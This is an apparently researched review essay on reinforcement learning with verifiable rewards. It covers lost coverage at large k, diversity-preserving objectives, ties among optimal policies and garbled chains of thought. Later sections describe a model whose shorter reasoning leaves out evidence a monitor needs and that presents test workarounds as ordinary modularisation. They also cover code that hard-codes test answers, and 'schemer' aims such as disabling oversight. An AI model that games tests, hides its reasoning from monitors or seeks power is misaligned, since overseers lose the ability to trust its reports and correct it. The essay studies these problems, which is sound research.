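Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when k, the number of attempts per problem, was small, but the base models solved more once k reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at k = 128. The paper concludes that training makes a model more efficient at finding solutions it could already produce, but leaves it unable to solve some problems it could solve before.

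The sampling settings may account for part of the loss. Yue and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6, which sharpens the distribution, and a top-p of 0.95, which drops the least likely tokens once the others cover 95% of the probability. If the software applies the temperature first, as is usual, and there are two possible next tokens, it never samples the less likely one if its original probability is below about 15%. These settings affect both models but remove more options from the one that is already more concentrated. The paper also includes results at other temperatures.

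Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, took up to 8,192 samples per mathematics problem and counted the correct answers each model found. The table gives some of their results across all domains, except for OLMo, which they tested only on mathematics.

| Trained model | Found by both | Gained in training | Lost in training | Found by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
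| Nemotron-1-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2-0425-1B | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

The table from Wu and colleagues counts problems gained and lost, not methods of solving a given problem. They describe the losses as a narrowing to fewer correct solutions, but they treat all texts that reach the same verified answer as one solution. In mathematics, the table's four categories add up to 1,547, the number of benchmark problems.

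Chance also moves problems between the categories. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts has a 44% chance of missing it in 8,192 samples. If training changed no success rates, gains and losses would be equal on average. The split of 175 losses to 48 gains is far too lopsided to be due to chance alone, but the split of 23 to 16 could be.

A more controlled comparison trains the same base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on the same dataset with either *DAPO*'s recipe or supervised fine-tuning. Over six mathematics benchmarks, the *DAPO* version gained 48 problems and lost 112, while the supervised version gained 101 and lost 50. Wu and colleagues conclude that the reinforcement learning objective causes the shrinkage. That conclusion is too strong, because supervised fine-tuning also used written solutions, which the *DAPO* training did not.

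### Entropy of tokens and entropy of answers

The same paper measures variety in two other ways. Token entropy is the average uncertainty over the next token, and answer entropy measures how widely the final answers vary over 32 attempts. *DAPO*'s 32B model had higher token entropy than its base model (0.29 against 0.18) but lower answer entropy (0.61 against 1.61). Answer entropy fell in every trained model that Wu and colleagues measured this way, while token entropy rose in some and fell in others.

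Answer entropy includes wrong answers, so it falls when accuracy rises. Suppose a model gives the right answer 43% of the time and otherwise picks evenly among ten wrong ones. If its success rate rises to 61% and nothing else changes, its answer entropy drops from 2.00 to 1.57 nats. When a problem has only one right answer, the way the model divides probability among accepted outputs has no effect on this measure.

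Token entropy has a different drawback, because most choices between tokens are about wording rather than method. The *DAPO* model's outputs also averaged about 5,000 tokens after training, compared with 1,400 before. The entropy of a text is the sum of the entropies of its tokens, so multiplying average entropy by average length gives a rough estimate of 260 nats before training and 1,450 after. The trained model produces a greater variety of texts, but those texts may still use fewer methods.

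### The objection that base models guess

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that pass@k overstates base models' reasoning ability because, over hundreds of attempts, a model can reach the correct integer answer through faulty reasoning. They propose CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the chain of thought (the written reasoning) are correct. A smaller language model judges the reasoning. On this metric, *DAPO*'s 32B model scores higher than its base model at every k up to 1,024.

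Yue and colleagues had anticipated this objection and checked some outputs by hand. Of the 25 hardest GSM8K problems that the base model solved at least once, it had at least one valid chain of thought for 24. For the hardest AIME 2024 problems it solved, it had one for five of six, excluding one ambiguous case. The trained model's counts were 23 of 25 and four of six. Guessing is a much smaller concern in programming because code has to pass every unit test, and base models overtook trained ones there too.

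These findings don't directly contradict each other, since they concern different models and problems. They also depend on how correct reasoning is defined. Wen and colleagues require the reasoning to be complete as well as accurate, and the trained model writes more than three times as much text as its base model. A judge that marks terse solutions as incomplete would favour the trained model even if both models used sound methods.

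Wen and colleagues also offer a theorem. It assumes that correct reasoning leads to the right answer with probability α, and incorrect reasoning with a lower probability β. If a fraction p of outputs contain correct reasoning, then in large groups the average GRPO advantages are

$$\frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \text{ for correct reasoning}, \qquad \frac{-p\,(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \text{ for incorrect reasoning}$$

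where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. With p = 0.3, α = 0.9 and β = 0.2, these are about +1.00 and −0.43. The paper concludes that p rises throughout training.

That conclusion holds under exact natural gradient in the tabular case, but it can fail under softmax gradient ascent, which favours individual outputs that are already likely. Suppose 1,000 solutions with correct reasoning share 30% of the probability, one flawed solution that happens to pass has another 30%, and thousands of rejected outputs share the rest. Correct reasoning always passes and incorrect reasoning passes 43% of the time, so the theorem's assumption about α and β holds. But the flawed solution is by far the most likely accepted output, so its probability grows and p falls from the start.

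### How training on one problem affects others

*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* attributes lost coverage to negative interference between problems. It tracks individual solutions, whereas Barakat and colleagues compare the success-rate gradients of whole prompts. The researchers sampled four base-model responses to each training problem and tracked the probabilities of the correct ones while training Qwen and Llama models. The updates increasingly lowered these probabilities. After about 300 steps, average pass@256 on four benchmarks had fallen below the base model's. Across pairs of checkpoints, more interference was associated with larger drops in pass@128.

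This measurement does not separate two changes. The base model's correct text may become less likely because the trained model fails the problem, or because it solves the problem with different text. The second change affects q without reducing J, so it need not reduce pass@k on that problem.

One result closely resembles the algebra and geometry example. Qwen2.5-Math models sometimes solve problems by writing code and sometimes in ordinary language. Ordinary language was initially more accurate on the training problems, while code was more accurate on Minerva. During training, the model gradually abandoned code even on Minerva, and it got worse at the problems it had solved with code. The two methods weren't exactly tied on the training problems, so the reward itself favoured ordinary language.

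### Where the dispute stands in 2026

The February 2026 version of *The Invisible Leash* still describes a definitive answer as an open challenge, but other experiments support the observation that base models outscore trained ones at large k. In *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, GRPO scored below the base model at large k in 10 of 12 comparisons across three models and four benchmarks. Lochab and colleagues also found that the base model overtook the trained one as k grew, using Qwen2.5-7B without a KL penalty.

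Studies that find trained models staying ahead of their base models often use fewer samples per problem. *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) found that three of four trained models kept a clear lead, but its largest k was 16, below the range where base models usually catch up. However, Wen and colleagues cite one model whose pass@k improved up to k = 1,024.

Researchers still dispute whether reinforcement learning with binary rewards must reduce coverage. Results with modified training methods suggest that it need not. *Random Policy Valuation Is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports better pass@1 and pass@256 than standard methods, using a verifier that still gives only 1 or 0, and describes strategies absent from the base model. The loss of coverage in standard runs therefore seems to depend on the training method.

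### A penalty on an uneven split

If the objective leaves q open, a term that ranks equally successful policies should be able to change q at little cost in success. Lochab and colleagues test this with a method called Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization (UCPO). For each prompt it maximises

$$\log J(\pi) - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(u\,\|\,q)$$

where u gives every accepted output the same probability and τ sets the strength of the penalty. The first term reaches its maximum, zero, when J = 1, and the second reaches zero only when q is uniform. Only the uniform-correct policy does both, so it is the unique optimum for every τ above zero. The gradient is

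$$\sum_{y\,\in\,\text{accepted set}} \big[(1-\tau)\,q(y) + \tau\,u(y)\big]\,\nabla\log\pi(y)$$

With τ = 0, each accepted output is weighted by its current share. A larger τ moves weight from common outputs to rare ones. Reversing the divergence to KL(q‖u) would keep the same minimum, but its gradient would weight each output by its current share, so it would do almost nothing to restore an output that has almost disappeared.

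Training can't sample from u, so UCPO reweights the accepted samples that it already has. In a group with n accepted samples, it multiplies the usual advantage of sample i by n wᵢ, where

$$w_i = \frac{1-\tau}{n} + \tau\,\frac{1/\pi(y_i)}{\sum_j 1/\pi(y_j)}$$

Suppose a group of eight contains y₁, y₂ and y₃ from the five-output example once each, along with five failures. GRPO gives each of the three an advantage of 1.29. UCPO with τ = 0.2 changes these to 1.42, 1.21 and 1.25. The total stays the same because the weights sum to 1, but the rarest output gets a larger share and the other two get less.

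### The implemented update and the objective

This reweighting doesn't follow the gradient of the stated objective. In the tabular case, we can compare how fast the log-ratio of two accepted outputs i and j changes under softmax updates, up to a positive factor.

| Update | Rate of change of log(qᵢ/qⱼ) |
|---|---|
| GRPO, large groups | (1 − J)(qᵢ − qⱼ) |
| Exact gradient of the UCPO objective | (1 − τ − J)(qᵢ − qⱼ) |
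| UCPO's reweighted advantages, large groups | (1 − τ)(1 − J)(qᵢ − qⱼ) |

With τ = 0.2, the exact gradient widens the leading output's lead until the success rate reaches 80%, then shrinks it. The reweighted version slows the growth of the lead by a fifth but never shrinks the lead. They differ because the exact gradient also lowers every output's score in proportion to its probability, which lowers the leading output's score the most. In a GRPO group the advantages sum to zero, so this effect cancels.

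When every sample passes, all the advantages are zero, so reweighting them has no effect. UCPO as implemented therefore changes how training reaches a policy that always passes, but doesn't break ties among such policies. This calculation doesn't explain the near-uniform split that Lochab and colleagues report in their 20-token experiment, which may have used a larger τ or a different form of the update.

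A verifier that checks only the final integer accepts random tokens followed by the right answer, and such texts vastly outnumber readable solutions. A language model that sampled uniformly from accepted texts would therefore almost always write gibberish before the answer. UCPO avoids this in practice because it reweights only texts that the model has sampled. A uniform split over strategies, as in parts of the paper's theory, would be a more sensible target, but UCPO's weights use the probabilities of individual texts.

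Those probabilities differ so much that if two 1,000-token solutions are 0.01 apart in average log-probability per token, one is about 22,000 times as likely as the other. Applied to whole texts, the formula therefore gives nearly all of the τ share to the least likely accepted sample, which will often be the longest. With three accepted samples and τ = 0.2, that sample gets 1.4 times its GRPO advantage and the other two get 0.8 times theirs. UCPO then amounts to a bonus for the least likely correct output, which is close to the idea in the title of *Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025), a paper Lochab and colleagues cite.

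### Results on language models

Lochab and colleagues compared UCPO with GRPO and other methods on three models, all without a KL penalty. The table gives average pass@1 and pass@64 over five benchmarks, in percent.

| Method | DeepSeek-Distill 1.5B | DeepSeek-Distill 7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 41.8 and 74.8 | 47.4 and 79.7 | 34.1 and 68.4 |
| Entropy term in the objective | 41.6 and 75.0 | 48.0 and 81.7 | 31.4 and 69.0 |
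| Entropy bonus in the advantage | 40.1 and 75.5 | 46.4 and 83.1 | 32.1 and 72.4 |
| Training for pass@k | 35.1 and 77.9 | 42.7 and 79.9 | 28.8 and 71.1 |
| Less weight on easy prompts | 39.1 and 77.4 | 46.7 and 81.2 | 31.8 and 71.6 |
| UCPO | 39.7 and 78.3 | 47.6 and 83.3 | 33.9 and 73.2 |

UCPO has the highest pass@64 on all three models. Its pass@1 is almost the same as GRPO's on the two 7B models and two points lower on the 1.5B model. This is roughly what one would expect from a term that ranks equally successful policies.

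The gains are smaller than they appear from the averages, because the two 30-problem AIME exams count as much as the larger benchmarks. The 7B DeepSeek model's largest gain, 10 points on AIME 2024, amounts to three problems. Based on the reported percentages, that model solved 13 more problems with UCPO than with GRPO, out of roughly 1,300 across all five benchmarks. The 1.5B model solved 17 more, and Qwen2.5-7B solved 26 more. UCPO therefore solved more problems on all three models, but the tables don't show how much the results vary across training seeds.

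Results for different values of τ on the 1.5B model also show that these runs stop far from the optimum. In theory, every τ above zero gives the same optimum, but average pass@64 on four benchmarks was 84.5% at τ = 0.2 and 80.9% at τ = 0.5, below GRPO's 81.9%. Lochab and colleagues attribute the decline to large, noisy weights. They chose 0.2 as the default based on its pass@64 on these same benchmarks, which slightly inflates the method's reported results on this model.

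A more direct measure of the split is the share of formulas in a correct solution that appear in no other correct solution to the same problem. The average share rose from 0.182 with GRPO to 0.215 with UCPO. Different notation for the same idea counts as a new formula, and the share tends to rise when there are fewer correct solutions to compare, so this measure too is imperfect as a guide to how many methods a model uses.

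The formula measure and pass@64 often rank methods differently. The entropy bonus in the advantage nearly matches UCPO's pass@64 on the 7B DeepSeek model, but it scores 0.181 on the formula measure, so its solutions are no more varied than GRPO's. The entropy term in the objective gives better pass@64 than GRPO on all three models but less varied formulas, at 0.154. Coverage across problems can therefore improve without more varied solutions to each problem.

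The method that gives less weight to easy prompts does not favor any correct output to a prompt over another, yet it achieves between 41% and 74% of UCPO's gain in pass@64 over GRPO. This also supports the conclusion that a large part of the lost coverage may come from how training weights different prompts.

### The splits that other methods aim at

Methods that increase diversity can have different targets. As Lochab and colleagues describe it, F-GRPO (Plyusov and colleagues, 2026) reduces updates from prompts with high success rates, because those prompts concentrate the policy most. This slows the concentration but doesn't specify how to divide probability among correct outputs. Differential smoothing (Gai and colleagues, 2025) uses the log-probabilities of whole outputs to counter training's tendency to exaggerate imbalances in the base model. Its analysis includes a KL penalty, whereas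 UCPO's does not.

Several other methods aim to keep the existing proportions among correct responses. LAD, by Li and Li (2026), replaces the usual objective with a divergence that preserves the previous policy's proportions. If every step did this exactly, the final model would keep the base model's proportions among correct responses, which are also the filtered model's. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* targets the filtered model directly, using alpha-divergences, a family that includes both directions of KL.

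The direction of a KL penalty affects how training gets to a split, even when the target is the same. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* proposes a method called SELF that penalises the forward divergence KL(a‖π) from the base model a, instead of the usual KL(π‖a). For a single prompt, the optimum with this penalty is

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\beta\,a(y)}{\lambda - R(y)}$$

where λ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. All accepted outputs have the same denominator, so they keep their base-model proportions, as they do with the usual penalty.

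The forward penalty is much better at restoring outputs that training has nearly eliminated, because it changes an output's score at a rate of β(a(y) − π(y)), which stays large as π(y) approaches zero. In the earlier case, 8,000 steps under the usual penalty raised a nearly lost output's probability only from 0.1% to 0.11%, while the forward penalty with the same settings raises it to 36%. But the forward penalty also keeps some probability on failing outputs. In the five-output example with β = 0.04, its optimum fails about 2% of the time, compared with a negligible failure rate under the usual penalty.

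SELF also trains only on problems the model gets wrong under greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at each step. It beat GRPO at large k in all 12 comparisons and the base model in nine, and its pass@1 was similar to GRPO's. On AIME 2025 with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the base model scored 48.2% at large k, GRPO 25.3% and SELF 51.8%. SELF changes both the penalty and the choice of problems, so these scores don't isolate the effect of either.

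He et al. take another approach, called ROVER. The theoretical version computes the probability Q that a token leads to an accepted output if every later token is chosen at random. It then samples tokens with probabilities proportional to e^(Q/ρ), where ρ is a temperature. In a toy task with four accepted three-letter sequences, ROVER found all four, while ordinary Q-learning settled on one. On three competition benchmarks with Qwen3-8B-Base, the language-model version reached a pass@1 of 22.6% and a pass@256 of 72.0%, compared with 14.4% and 55.2% for the best standard method.

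The toy task has one accepted sequence for each first letter, and this symmetry hides a bias in the sampling rule. Suppose instead that three accepted sequences began with A and one with B. Sampling uniformly over the accepted sequences would favour A by 3 to 1, as would sampling in proportion to Q itself. In the same tree, ROVER with ρ = 0.05 would favour A by about 12 to 1, and a lower temperature would increase the imbalance.

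### Which split is best

The best split depends on how people will use the model. Suppose y₁, y₂ and y₃ are methods that all work in training, but one of them, chosen at random, stops working afterwards. The table gives the chance of at least one success for each policy from the five-output example.

| Policy | 1 attempt | 2 attempts | 4 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform-correct policy | 66.7% | 88.9% | 98.8% |
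| Filtered model | 66.7% | 87.9% | 98.1% |
| Point-mass policy | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

With one attempt, all three policies do equally well on average. The uniform split does better on a single attempt only against an adversary who disables the most common method, which is the case Lochab and colleagues prove. When a user can make several attempts and check the results, some variety helps a lot, but a perfectly uniform split adds little more in this example. A uniform split would add more if the base model strongly preferred one method. With a base split of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the filtered model would succeed within four attempts only 69% of the time.

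The filtered model draws on what the base model has already learned about which texts people write, so its accepted outputs are mostly readable solutions, whereas samples from a uniform distribution over texts would be mostly gibberish. It also stays as close to the base model as a perfect policy can, which should limit forgetting if the relation reported in *RL's Razor* holds. However, it inherits the base model's flaws. With the figures from the CoT-Pass@K example (p = 0.3, α = 0.9 and β = 0.2), about a third of its accepted outputs would contain incorrect reasoning.

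A single answer makes sense when users see only one output and developers want predictable behaviour. Developers can inspect one solution much more thoroughly than thousands, and if they choose a sound one, none of the policy's outputs contain faulty reasoning. But ordinary training may converge on the most likely accepted output or on one favoured by sampling noise, regardless of whether its reasoning is sound, and either could be a flawed solution that passes the verifier.

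A policy that always gives the same answer is also a poor starting point for further training. Suppose a new task rewards only y₁. The filtered model already produces y₁ in 20% of its attempts, so GRPO soon has successes to reinforce. A policy that always produces y₂ never succeeds, and GRPO makes no update from a group of attempts that all fail.

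## What optimality leaves open about reasoning text and aims

A flawed solution can pass because the verifier usually checks only the final answer or, for code, test results. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) defines outcome-based training as training in which the reward depends on the transcript only through its last token.

Suppose four transcripts end in the same correct integer. One contains a clear and valid argument, another mixes languages and stray words, a third makes two errors that cancel out, and the fourth has no reasoning. All four earn a reward of 1, so a policy can split its probability among them in any way and still be optimal. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) compares the reasoning text, or chain of thought, to a network's internal activations. Training supervises neither directly and changes them only through their contribution to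 a rewarded answer. The reasoning can therefore contain things that training would penalise in the final response, such as an intention to misbehave.

Two styles of reasoning earn the same expected reward only if they lead to correct answers equally often. In the task that *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* studies, the prompt lists the links of two separate chains of points, and the model has to name the last point on the chain containing a given starting point. A transformer can't produce the answer in a single step, so a policy that skips the intermediate points can't succeed reliably. But the reward doesn't determine how the model writes those points. If the model swapped the names of points 3 and 7 throughout its reasoning and swapped them back for the answer, it would be right just as often.

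### Mixed languages in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with GRPO directly from a base model. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the reward depended on whether the answer was correct and whether the reasoning was enclosed in tags, but not on what the reasoning contained. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but the reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese.

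The run had a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001, so the objective did break ties, though very weakly. If clear and mixed-language reasoning pass equally often, going from 99% clear to 99% mixed adds 4.5 nats of divergence and lowers the objective by 0.0045. A gain of half a percentage point in accuracy would outweigh that. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty soon measured distance from a policy that might already have drifted.

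For the next model, R1, the developers added a language-consistency reward, equal to the share of words in the reasoning that belong to the target language. They tested its effect on a 7-billion-parameter distilled model. Language consistency stayed stable during training with the reward and gradually deteriorated without it. With the reward, mathematics scores were comparable and coding scores slightly worse. The developers kept it despite the lower coding scores because people prefer readable reasoning.

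Besides breaking ties, the new reward can give a less accurate policy a higher score if its language is more consistent. If correctness and language count equally, a policy that passes 95% of the time and writes only in the target language scores 1.95, while one that always passes but writes 10% of its words in another language scores 1.90. The language term also doesn't measure meaning, so fluent nonsense in the target language gets the full language bonus.

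*Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) finds that reasoning can drift consistently toward the language that dominated pretraining. Under GRPO, reasoning in several languages reverted to it, and performance in languages with little training data fell sharply. The starting model therefore strongly influences the language of the reasoning. Part of this influence may come through the reward, since a model that reasons more accurately in its dominant language will earn the reward more often in that language.

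### Garbled reasoning and its disputed measurement

Jose examined 14 models in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025). R1, R1-Zero and another reasoning model, QwQ, often wrote nonsensical phrases, random words and foreign characters before giving a coherent final response. The Claude models' reasoning was more legible. Jose attributes the problem to reinforcement learning because DeepSeek-V3, the base model for R1 and R1-Zero, almost never produced illegible text.

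Jose found that accuracy dropped heavily when a model received only the legible parts of its reasoning, which suggests that the garbled text is useful to the model. But across many responses to the same question, legibility had no real correlation with success. The two results are compatible because a model may depend on the particular text it has written even if a different, legible text would have worked as well. In that case, the legible and illegible transcripts have nearly the same expected reward.

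*R1 CoT illegibility revisited* repeated the same R1 experiment through a different hosting provider and got an average illegibility score of 2.30, compared with 4.30 in the original. No response scored above 5, whereas 29.4% had scored above 7 in the original. Both providers appeared to store the model's weights at the same numerical precision. Some of the garbling may therefore come from the software that runs the model, so the contrast between R1 and its base model is weaker evidence about training than it first seemed.

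Experiments that train the models themselves avoid part of this problem. *Exploring reinforcement learning effects on chain of thought* describes GRPO runs on two small models distilled from R1. With a sampling temperature of 1.5 and an entropy bonus, accuracy on grade-school problems stayed stable or rose while nonsense words gradually spread through the reasoning. Lowering the temperature to 1.3 or removing the bonus prevented nearly all of the nonsense. The reasoning needed for the answer remained readable between the nonsense words, so the model seemed to have learned to ignore them.

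The same project reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so that training rewarded distance from the reference model. The models often still solved the problems correctly but then added hundreds of random or repeated characters. This is a clear, if artificial, example of breaking a tie, because the extra characters changed the KL term without affecting the answer.

Readable reasoning can still be a poor guide to how the model reached its answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) measures whether the reasoning affects the answer and whether it is explicit enough to lead an outside checker to the same answer. It concludes that outcome rewards alone are not enough to ensure either property. Training first on a small set of good examples improved both properties, as did rewarding the properties directly. The direct reward preserved final accuracy,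 so policies with similar success rates can differ in how much their reasoning affects their answers.

Results in this area are hard to compare because, as *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) notes, studies define legibility inconsistently. Some ask a person or a strong language model whether a reasoning trace is easy to follow. A trace can pass that test but leave out a step that only a strong model could supply.

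### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published on September 3, reports that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. The overview does not give a cause.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, in tests without any instruction to evade monitoring, most of the decline came from shorter reasoning that left out the evidence a monitor needs. Astra also produced empty or nearly empty reasoning more often. The gap narrowed when the two models' reasoning was equally long, but it persisted in some tests.

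Separately, Astra has more control over its reasoning than Sol. When users gave instructions about the reasoning itself, such as to alternate upper-case and lower-case letters, and the reasoning was about 1,000 tokens long, Astra complied 60.9% of the time and Sol 16.1%. Astra's control increased during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI is still investigating why. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on the reasoning by grading it.

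OpenAI also doubts that architectural changes explain the greater control. Outside critics had focused on reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which reuse layers and can do more computation without writing text. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about the precedent for other companies.

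As a model becomes more capable, transcripts with and without written reasoning can come to earn the same reward. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that Astra has a time horizon of 30.9 minutes on mathematics problems when it writes no reasoning, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. If Sol can solve a problem only by writing out the steps, an outcome reward reinforces writing them. If Astra can solve the same problem with or without them, both approaches earn the same reward. This might contribute to Astra's shorter reasoning, but a penalty on long outputs could have the same effect.

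### Code that only passes the tests

A verifier can check more about a program than about an integer, but a finite set of tests still accepts some incorrect programs. Suppose the prompt asks for a function that recognises leap years, and the tests use 1900, 1996, 2000 and 2023. A program that returns "yes" for 1996 and 2000 and "no" for everything else passes all four tests, so it earns the same reward as a correct program.

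The correct program and the shortcut tie only if the model can write the correct program every time. If the correct approach succeeds in 60% of attempts and the shortcut always succeeds, the shortcut has the higher expected reward. If the tests contradict the instructions, only a shortcut can pass.

More tests shrink the accepted set. Testing ten extra years chosen at random would expose the leap-year shortcut about 94% of the time, and the shortcut would pass fifty such tests only about once in a million attempts. Random tests work well against shortcuts that are often wrong, but a program that is wrong only for years divisible by 100 would pass fifty of them more than half the time.

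The reward also doesn't determine how the model describes its code, so reading the reasoning may not reveal shortcuts. OpenAI's Impossible Coding Tasks test checks whether a monitor can recognise such workarounds from the chain of thought. Astra often described its workaround as ordinary code modularisation, while Sol more openly described its own as bypassing the constraint. OpenAI says Astra's description is not necessarily deliberate concealment, and attributes much of the difference to what the monitor counted as a workaround.

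### Prompts outside the training set

The objective averages success over the training prompts, so behaviour on other prompts does not affect it. A policy that solves every training problem and answers everything else with gibberish is optimal. This would be true even if the verifier accepted only one output for each training prompt, which would make the optimal policy unique on those prompts. A KL penalty computed only on the training prompts does not help either.

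In practice, training on some prompts does change behaviour on others, because the model uses the same weights for all of them. A larger and more varied training set rules out more policies, but rare failures can still go undetected. Suppose a policy follows a rule that fails on one problem in 100,000. A training set of 17,000 random problems, about the size of the one in *DAPO*, has an 84% chance of containing no problem on which the rule fails. In that case, the policy earns the same training reward as one that never fails.

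### From optimal behaviour to aims

Behaviour off the training prompts matters most in the debate over what a trained system aims at. Suppose one system tries to solve the problem it receives, and another tries to get a high reward. If they produce the same outputs with the same probabilities on every training prompt, they have the same success rate and the same split among accepted outputs, so the verifier's measurements can't distinguish them. A policy's optimality therefore doesn't show whether the system pursues reward.

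Alex Turner, who posts as TurnTrout, argued against the first inference in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it would reliably choose getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. An agent never faces that choice in training that rewards only completed tasks. In one of his examples, the agent gets a reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object. Selecting for reward then selects equally strongly for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects.

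Turner argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. If an agent is rewarded for picking up litter, and did so because it recognised the litter, the update strengthens that recognition and the habit of acting on it. The update strengthens thoughts about reward only if they were already contributing to the agent's choices. Turner later clarified that the essay is about model-free policy-gradient methods, such as PPO and REINFORCE, which learn without building a separate model of their environment. GRPO is also a method of this kind.

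Turner also predicts that reward will probably not be such an agent's primary aim. A tie among optimal policies is not enough to support that prediction. One of his additional arguments is that a capable agent that already cares about something else will avoid being turned into a reward seeker, because it would then stop pursuing what it currently cares about. He does not claim to rule out agents that strongly value reward.

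### Objections to Turner's argument

In the discussion below the essay, Paul Christiano argues that the policies don't really tie. A system that understands the world well will tend to do better by choosing the actions it expects to earn reward than by trying to complete the task, so gradient descent should favour reward-seeking over time. Limited exploration would produce a system that aims to complete the task only if reward and completion matched perfectly in practice, which he considers an extremely strong condition. Lukas Finnveden adds that with human feedback, a system can almost always do slightly better by considering what the human will rate highest.

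This objection is weaker when the verifier is a program that compares two integers, since flattery can't change the result. But answer keys contain mistakes. Suppose the key is wrong on 2% of the problems, and a capable model could predict which ones. A system that aims for the truth then passes 98% of the time, while one that aims to pass the verifier does so every time, so the objective favours the second system.

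A two-point advantage may still not determine the outcome. GRPO can't reinforce the key's wrong answer until the model has produced it, and learning can be slow even then, as Mei and colleagues' experiment with nearly equal rewards showed. Richard Ngo argues more generally that incomplete exploration may give agents other goals before training converges. Steven Byrnes notes that regularisation could favour one policy even if another consistently earns slightly more reward.

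One respondent in *When is reward ever the optimization target* raises a different objection, arguing that Turner's thesis fails even for model-free policy gradients because of meta-learning. In meta-learning, training produces a policy that contains its own learning algorithm. That inner algorithm could seek reward even though the outer update only reinforces past behaviour. This possibility counts against the claim that policy gradients never produce reward seekers, but it doesn't show that ordinary training on mathematics problems produces them.

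### What else could favour one aim

Since several aims can earn full reward, we need to know what else makes one of them more likely. Mallen and co-authors addressed this in 2025 with the behavioral selection model, which a follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, explains in more detail. The model compares "cognitive patterns", meaning whatever inside a system drives its choices, by how much the actions they cause in training help to get them selected. The post describes three candidates.

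| Pattern | What it pursues | What to expect after training |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeker | Reward, or continued influence over the system's behaviour | New ways of getting what it seeks, as opportunities arise |
| Schemer | Long-term power, in the service of almost any goal | Attempts to gain power, such as disabling oversight |
| Kludge | A collection of things that went with reward in training, such as hard-coding test answers | Little ability to pursue unprecedented strategies |

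A model with any of the three patterns would exploit a weak verifier during training, so a developer who sees it hard-code test answers can't tell which pattern is responsible. The difference matters later, because a competent reward seeker would find new strategies as its abilities grow and a kludge probably wouldn't.

According to a footnote, the claim that the three patterns behave identically in training assumes a unique optimum. Binary rewards violate this assumption, since a schemer and a kludge could write different accepted outputs and earn the same reward. The differences might be evidence about their aims, but they could just as easily be matters of style, and the reward would not favor either output.

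The post presents an argument but no experimental data, and it acknowledges that the model leaves out influences that may matter more than selection. A system might revise its aims through reflection, and systems that exchange information after deployment might develop new aims together, much as human culture changes what people want.

### How far the argument from ties reaches

Many policies that look equivalent have different expected rewards. Real models succeed less than 100% of the time, so any style of reasoning that raises the success rate has an advantage, whether it is clear or garbled.

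Length penalties also break ties. In *Exploring reinforcement learning effects on chain of thought*, one reward function subtracted 0.002 in most runs for each token an output was above or below a target length. A correct answer 230 tokens too long therefore received 0.54 instead of 1. After about 30,000 training examples with a target of 50 tokens, the model mostly stopped doing useful computation and adjusted its text to be exactly 50 tokens long. The project found no good examples of compressed reasoning that was illegible but still worked. GRPO's length normalisation can also influence which solution the model learns, by changing the path of training. None of these effects necessarily favours the reasoning or the aim that developers want.

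Even when policies tie, the result of training may be predictable. In the same project's high-temperature runs, many of the same nonsense words, including "Schedulers" and "Illuminate", appeared across different random seeds. The words did not seem to help with the answers. If the reward didn't favour them, their recurrence suggests a shared cause, such as the starting model or the training procedure.

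Pretraining could influence aims in a similar way. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* proposes that learning to predict human writing, including dialogue and stories, helps explain why AI training tends to produce human-like systems. If so, reinforcement learning starts from a model that already represents many kinds of character, and training will instill some aims much more easily than others that would earn the same reward.
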